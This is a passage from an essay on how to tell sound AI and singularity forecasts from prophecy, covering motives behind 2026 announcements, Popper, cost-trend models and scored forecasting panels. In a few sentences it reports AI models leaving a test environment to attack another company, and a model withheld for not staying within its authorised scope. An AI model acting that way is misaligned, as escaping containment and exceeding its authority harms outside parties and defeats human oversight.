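Fisher and Severini think the disagreement depends less on technical knowledge than either side admits. In their account, believers and sceptics differ over whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and the long-run shape of technological change. A detailed understanding of today's systems doesn't answer these questions. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

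### What a motive can show

People most often doubt the announcements of 2026 because the speakers profit from them. Mint points out that when Altman gave his interview, OpenAI had indicated that it was preparing to sell shares to the public later in the year. Hassabis spoke at the end of a two-hour presentation of Google's products. Altman also criticized his competitors in the interview, calling their visions of the future "quite terrifying". He presented a choice between liberty and "AI authoritarianism", in which a single company controls the most powerful model, and announcing that the decisive moment has come makes that choice sound urgent.

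But critics of the announcements have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting AI companies. LeCun co-founded a company that develops a rival approach to AI, meant to understand the physical world, and he criticised Musk by pointing to what current systems can't do there. The investor Marc Andreessen accuses people who warn about AI of being "naive ideologues" or opportunists. He says some company heads want regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. An interest isn't enough to refute a claim, since otherwise all these claims would be false, including pairs that contradict each other.

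Huang's view is hard to explain by money alone. He called the singularity made up, even though Nvidia sells most of the chips used in the AI boom and he had as much to gain from excitement about AI as Altman did.

Motives matter when a claim rests only on the speaker's word. Altman and Musk offered no evidence that others could check, and their interests are a good reason to trust them less. Anthropic had at least as strong an interest in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof, so the company's motives no longer matter to whether it is correct. Some figures fall between these two cases, such as the share of research that a company says its AI does, because outsiders can seldom check them fully.

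Companies' actions can also be more informative than their statements. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Mythos because people could use it to get past security protections across the internet. By June, according to ABC News, Anthropic had made an equally powerful model available to some customers. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and the Associated Press reported that it paused training of its latest models in September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

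Sceptics can reply that calling a product too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising, and that Anthropic's restraint lasted only about two months. Advertising may explain a single announcement, but repeated pauses are harder to explain, since a company that stops training loses time to its rivals. The pauses are fairly good evidence that the managers believed in the danger, but they are not evidence of a singularity, because a model can be dangerous in the hands of a hacker, or escape from a test, without being able to design its successor.

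Many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. Williams notes that belief in rapid progress is common among AI pioneers and successful forecasters outside the companies. They may be wrong, but a financial interest in OpenAI doesn't explain their opinion.

Critics can contribute to hype too. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. His examples included critics who said social media platforms could control people's minds, which was close to what the platforms were telling advertisers. Riemer and Peter find the same fault in reports of the Hugging Face attack. According to Srugim's summary, they argue that talk of an agent getting out of control shifts the blame from bad engineering and management to the technology. Critics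 who describe the attack as the awakening of a superintelligence also make OpenAI's product sound more powerful than the evidence allows.

A company's belief in a premise doesn't make it false, which limits Vinsel's point. OpenAI's models did leave their test environment and attack another company, so someone who warns about that is reporting a fact. But concluding from it that machines have outgrown human control repeats an advertising claim.

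### Williams's case for taking the direction seriously

Dan Williams, a philosopher who writes about belief and misinformation, proposed a middle position in November 2026. He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three predictions. The first is that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, the second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and the third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps by compressing a century of technological progress into a decade. Each prediction specifies a direction of change, a speed and a scale, and Williams thinks the strongest objections affect only the speed and scale.

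His case for the direction rests on evidence other than announcements. Besides the Riemann proof and METR's measurements, he cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. One such miss proves little, since an event with a 2.3% probability should still happen about once in 43 cases. It counts for more alongside the other forecasts of AI progress that turned out too low.

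His first reason for doubting the speed is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and a transformation within a few years would be the largest and fastest in history. Earlier inventions of comparable breadth, such as electricity, took decades to change how people live. He admits this isn't proof. The sceptics he respects, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, don't deny that AI is improving rapidly or assume that machines can never match people.

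Kokotajlo's record fits this division well. Williams says Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the following five years has held up surprisingly well. His group's later scenario, *AI 2027*, also described the right kind of progress but predicted too fast a pace for 2025.

Williams concludes that sceptics have to allow for the possibility that the believers are right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions. His argument implies that exaggeration by some advocates doesn't justify ignoring the subject. But it doesn't provide a date, and many decisions depend on one. A government that expects AI to do most research within three years has to act at once, while one that expects it in thirty can wait for better evidence.

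## How to tell extrapolation from prophecy

People who act on a forecast date need to know how far to trust it. The philosopher Karl Popper offered a starting point for telling extrapolation from prophecy in his book *The Poverty of Historicism* and his lecture "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences". He argued against Marxists and others who believed that history follows laws towards a fixed end, a belief he called historicism. Much of his argument also applies to singularity forecasts.

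### Eclipses and revolutions

Popper held that a scientific prediction normally has the form "if X happens, Y will happen". For example, if someone hangs two pounds on a kind of thread that can hold only one, the thread will break. A prophecy has the form "Y will happen", with no condition.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper argued that astronomers are not making prophecies when they predict eclipses centuries ahead, because they also reason from laws and conditions. They can look so far ahead only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society is none of these.

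Popper also distinguished laws, which hold wherever their conditions occur, from trends, which are facts about one stretch of history. Even a trend with a good explanation lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, as the website Farnam Street notes in its discussion of the book. Moore's law is a trend, despite its name, because it continues only while chip makers can shrink transistors and find customers who will pay for them. Popper gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law.

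Karl Popper's most general argument is that new knowledge changes history, and nobody can know today what researchers will discover only later. Singularity forecasts seem especially vulnerable to this argument because they are largely forecasts of discoveries. Perone criticised Kurzweil along these lines in *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017). He objected to presenting the predictions as science, not to the predictions themselves.

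Taken strictly, Popper's standard would rule out almost every forecast of something new. We haven't observed many civilisations building intelligent machines, so no law covers the case. But a government that makes no plans for a singularity is still relying on a forecast that none will happen soon, and no law supports that forecast either.

Popper did allow for more modest predictions. His 1957 preface, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, accepts predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A forecaster can therefore say when computing will reach a given price if the present trend continues, and add how often similar trends have continued. Forecasts of this kind can cover unprecedented events that would come about through familiar steps.

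The argument about knowledge also leaves room for extrapolating trends that depend on future inventions. Nobody in 1980 could have described the solar panels of 2013 in detail, because that would have meant inventing them. But the price of panels fell by about 10% a year between 1980 and 2013, and a forecaster could have extended that trend without knowing what the inventions would be.

Adding a condition to a prediction helps only if other people can check the condition. Mises Wire mentions a defence of Marx on the grounds that he made no unconditional predictions. If the condition is as vague as "unless society changes", no evidence can count against the prediction, and it remains a prophecy.

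### Forecasting the price of a technology

The best evidence that trends can be useful without being laws comes from prices. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to the data before a chosen date and compared its forecast with what followed, a method called hindcasting. One of the six was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

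Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. William Nordhaus had proposed a more flexible law that combines the two. It fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

Moore's law and Wright's law performed alike because production usually grew exponentially, so time and experience rose together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is right. It also doesn't show what causes progress, which matters when conditions change. If production levelled off, Wright's law would predict slower progress, but Moore's law would not. AI forecasters face the same difficulty, because spending and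 computing power have both risen along with AI performance.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the forecaster has to start from the higher cost.

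A forecast for τ years ahead has two sources of error. Every year adds a shock, and τ independent shocks have a total variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies its error by τ, which adds K²τ²/m. The expected squared error is therefore approximately

K²(τ + τ²/m),

with a small correction because the forecaster has to estimate K as well. When a forecast looks further ahead than its record reaches back, τ is larger than m, and error in the estimated trend outweighs the accumulated shocks.

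Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 for solar panels from 33 yearly changes. The table applies these estimates to a product that costs 100 today. Its ranges extend two standard deviations either way and should contain about 95% of outcomes. In real data, good and bad years tend to come in runs, which roughly doubles the squared error of long forecasts. The last column uses a version of the formula that accounts for this.

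| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range if shocks are independent | Range if good and bad years come in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 67–123 | 67–123 |
| 5 | 61 | 30–125 | 24–156 |
| 10 | 37 | 12–109 | 9–158 |
| 20 | 14 | 2–74 | 1–136 |

The top of the forecast price range is less than twice the bottom for one year ahead, but about a hundred times the bottom for twenty years ahead. Even after prices have fallen for about 33 years, the product could cost more in twenty years than it does now.

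Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. By 2024 they sold for about 10 cents, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 money. The model's central forecast for 2024 was 27 cents, more than three times the actual price, but the actual price was within its 95% range, which went down to about 6 cents.

Farmer and Lafond checked the method with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using six years of data to forecast up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew the further ahead the hindcasts went, much as the formula predicts, once they allowed for runs of good and bad years. But they started with 66 technologies and kept only those whose costs fell clearly over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. They left out nuclear electricity, for example, because its cost had risen.

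The formula also assumes that the average rate of change stays constant, so it can't measure how likely the rate is to speed up. A forecast of infinite growth depends on the rate speeding up.

### Seven tests

In a 1945 passage that Perone quotes, Popper wrote that prophets run little risk of being exposed, because no sharp line separates modest forecasts from prophecy. A single yes-or-no test would therefore misjudge many forecasts. The seven tests below draw on his argument, the research on technology costs and the mistakes in the earlier cases.

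A forecast should define the event it predicts clearly enough that two people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether it has happened. Otherwise, a forecaster can claim success by changing what "singularity" means.

**Choosing the index before fitting** prevents a forecaster from trying many and picking one that seems to accelerate by luck. If someone tries twenty unrelated indexes, each with a 5% chance of seeming to accelerate by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Keeping the same index also prevents the forecaster from hiding a slowdown by switching to another.

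Comparing rival curves on data not used to fit them exposes those that describe the past well but predict badly, as Nordhaus's law did. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes researchers who fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within their forecast range. This result supports forecasting a few years ahead, but not twenty years ahead.

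**An extrapolation's error range should include doubt about the choice of curve.** Most published ranges leave out this doubt, which makes them too narrow. An exponential never becomes infinite, so a forecaster who considers it and a hyperbola equally likely can't put the chance that the index becomes infinite by any given date above 50%, however precisely the hyperbola fits.

A forecast should also state its range in numbers, so that readers can score it. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists a forecast by the group Samotsvety that gives about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which readers can't score because it doesn't give a probability.

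One test is whether the forecaster states what causes the trend and what conditions it depends on, rather than treating it as a law. If a forecaster says that AI improves because companies keep spending more on training, readers know to expect slower progress when spending stops growing. With only a curve, they can't tell whether a change in the industry affects the forecast.

A forecast for 2045 can't be shown wrong until 2045 unless it includes earlier checkpoints. Each checkpoint has to measure something for which the competing curves predict different values by that point. Growth rates showed that the 1960 population forecast was wrong well before population totals did.

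**Checking for a public record of revisions** catches forecasters who quietly move a date or mention only their successes. FutureSearch plotted how named forecasters changed their AGI dates and found that most famous people in AI give no specific date or never update it. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. Such changes are a good sign if the forecaster explains them, because the evidence also changed. This test works only if old forecasts stay public. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, for example, checked forecasts that MIT Technology Review had published and found them poor.

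### The eight cases compared

The table applies the tests to all eight cases. When a case contains several forecasts, the entries describe most of them and name the exceptions.

| Case | Defined event | Index fixed first | Rivals on unseen data | Range covers the curve | Cause and conditions | Checkpoints | Public revisions | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 1960 | Yes, though impossible | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, every year | No new date | Failed by the late 1990s |
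| Milestones | No rule for a milestone | No | No | No | Weak | Modis only | Modis reported a miss | One curve failed, others open |
| Price of computing | Several versions | Changed in 2000 | No | No range | Cause yes, few conditions | Yes, many | Dates kept, trend redescribed | Prices behind, 2029 open |
| World output | Usually | Yes, but early data weak | Productivity only | Rarely | Usually | Yes, growth rates | Roodman only | Growth too slow for 2047 |
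| Machine translation | Yes, later blurred | No, later replaced | No | No range | Yes | Unpublished since 2022 | Date moved, no explanation | No announced arrival |
| Length of AI tasks | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Yes, each new model | Yes | Good for months ahead, infinity untested |
| AI improving AI | Yes, tenfold speed-up | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Few | Too recent | Condition not yet met |
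| Claims of 2026 | No | None | No | No | No | Almost none | No | False in the usual senses |

Most of the forecasters gave a cause, but no case fully passes the test on rival curves or the test on error range. The forecasters took more care to explain why growth should accelerate than to test whether it would. Early data often isn't enough to tell rival curves apart, but the forecasters could easily have published a wider error range, and hardly any did.

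Extrapolation differs from prophecy most clearly in how soon readers can discover a mistake. Anyone can check a forecast of population, output or task length against new figures within a few years. No such figures exist for milestones or for the announcements of 2026.

Ranking forecasts by the number of tests they pass would be misleading, because the tests aren't equally important. Most of the other tests are useless if the forecast event is undefined, whereas having no revisions yet isn't a fault in a new model. The 1960 forecast does better on the tests than several later ones, but its date was wrong. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast may still come true, even though it has no error range.

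Passing the tests makes a forecast informative, but it can still be wrong. Outcomes should fall outside a well-calibrated 90% range one time in ten, so a forecaster whose ranges never miss has made them too wide. A forecast that fails the tests can also turn out to be right by chance. If a hundred people each pick a different year of this century for an event, and it happens this century, one of them will be right without knowing anything about it.

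### Forecasts that someone scores

Expert panels and forecasting platforms meet several of the tests by design. Their organisers write the question first, collect probabilities and keep the answers, so they can score the forecasts later. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 scored 0.95 on that question, while someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25. One surprise can ruin a score, so judging skill requires an average over many questions.

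The Olympiad question came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants included superforecasters and subject experts, and that the two groups did about equally well overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. Their skill in forecasting other subjects evidently didn't prevent this error.

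The institute's newer panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about one time in twenty, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.

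In spring 2026 the panel forecast what METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be at the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

Expert forecasts can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, so these results don't justify shifting every expert date in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond point out that expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for decades. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a comparison of six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and statistical models predicted.

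The panel's AGI forecast also has a condition that readers can easily miss, and a headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" would omit it. The institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median year was 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Their median probability for that was 80%. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

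A well-run panel can still ask a poor question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) objected that the slowest of three scenarios for 2030 already described something close to AGI. Participants who expected much less had no scenario that matched their view. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, which isn't the same as the probability that it will happen. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after the criticism.

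The Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" moved later while AI systems were improving quickly, the opposite of what the benchmark results might suggest. In December 2025, about 1,700 forecasters put the date in October 2027. By 26 July 2026, the forecast was 23 August 2028. The date had moved ten months later in about seven months, so the expected wait had grown from 22 months to 25.

The definition may explain the later date. It requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game within a limited time. AI companies have little reason to build one system that does all of this, so their models could become much more useful without meeting the definition. The later date is therefore weak evidence of slower progress. The archive is still valuable because it lets anyone see how far the forecast moved.

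### The same tests for sceptics

Perone quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Pinker pointed to domed cities, jet-pack commuting and other futures that never arrived. He was right that imagining a future is not evidence that it will happen. But he listed only failures, and aeroplanes, organ transplants and video calls also began as fantasies. He also gave no date, no index and no result that would count against his forecast.

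Counting correct predictions gives sceptics an unfair advantage. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, someone who says "not this year" every January from 2026 will be right fourteen times and wrong once, without knowing anything about the timing. Probabilities for particular years would show whether the sceptic anticipated the change.

A sceptical forecast can pass the tests as easily as any other. For example, a sceptic could give an 80% chance that no AI system will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month on METR's tasks before the end of 2028, because companies can't keep increasing their spending on training at the present rate. The sceptic could add that the longest horizon should still be below 80 hours at the end of 2027. If it passes 80 hours sooner, or keeps growing at the same rate after spending levels off, the sceptic would have to revise the forecast or the reason for it.
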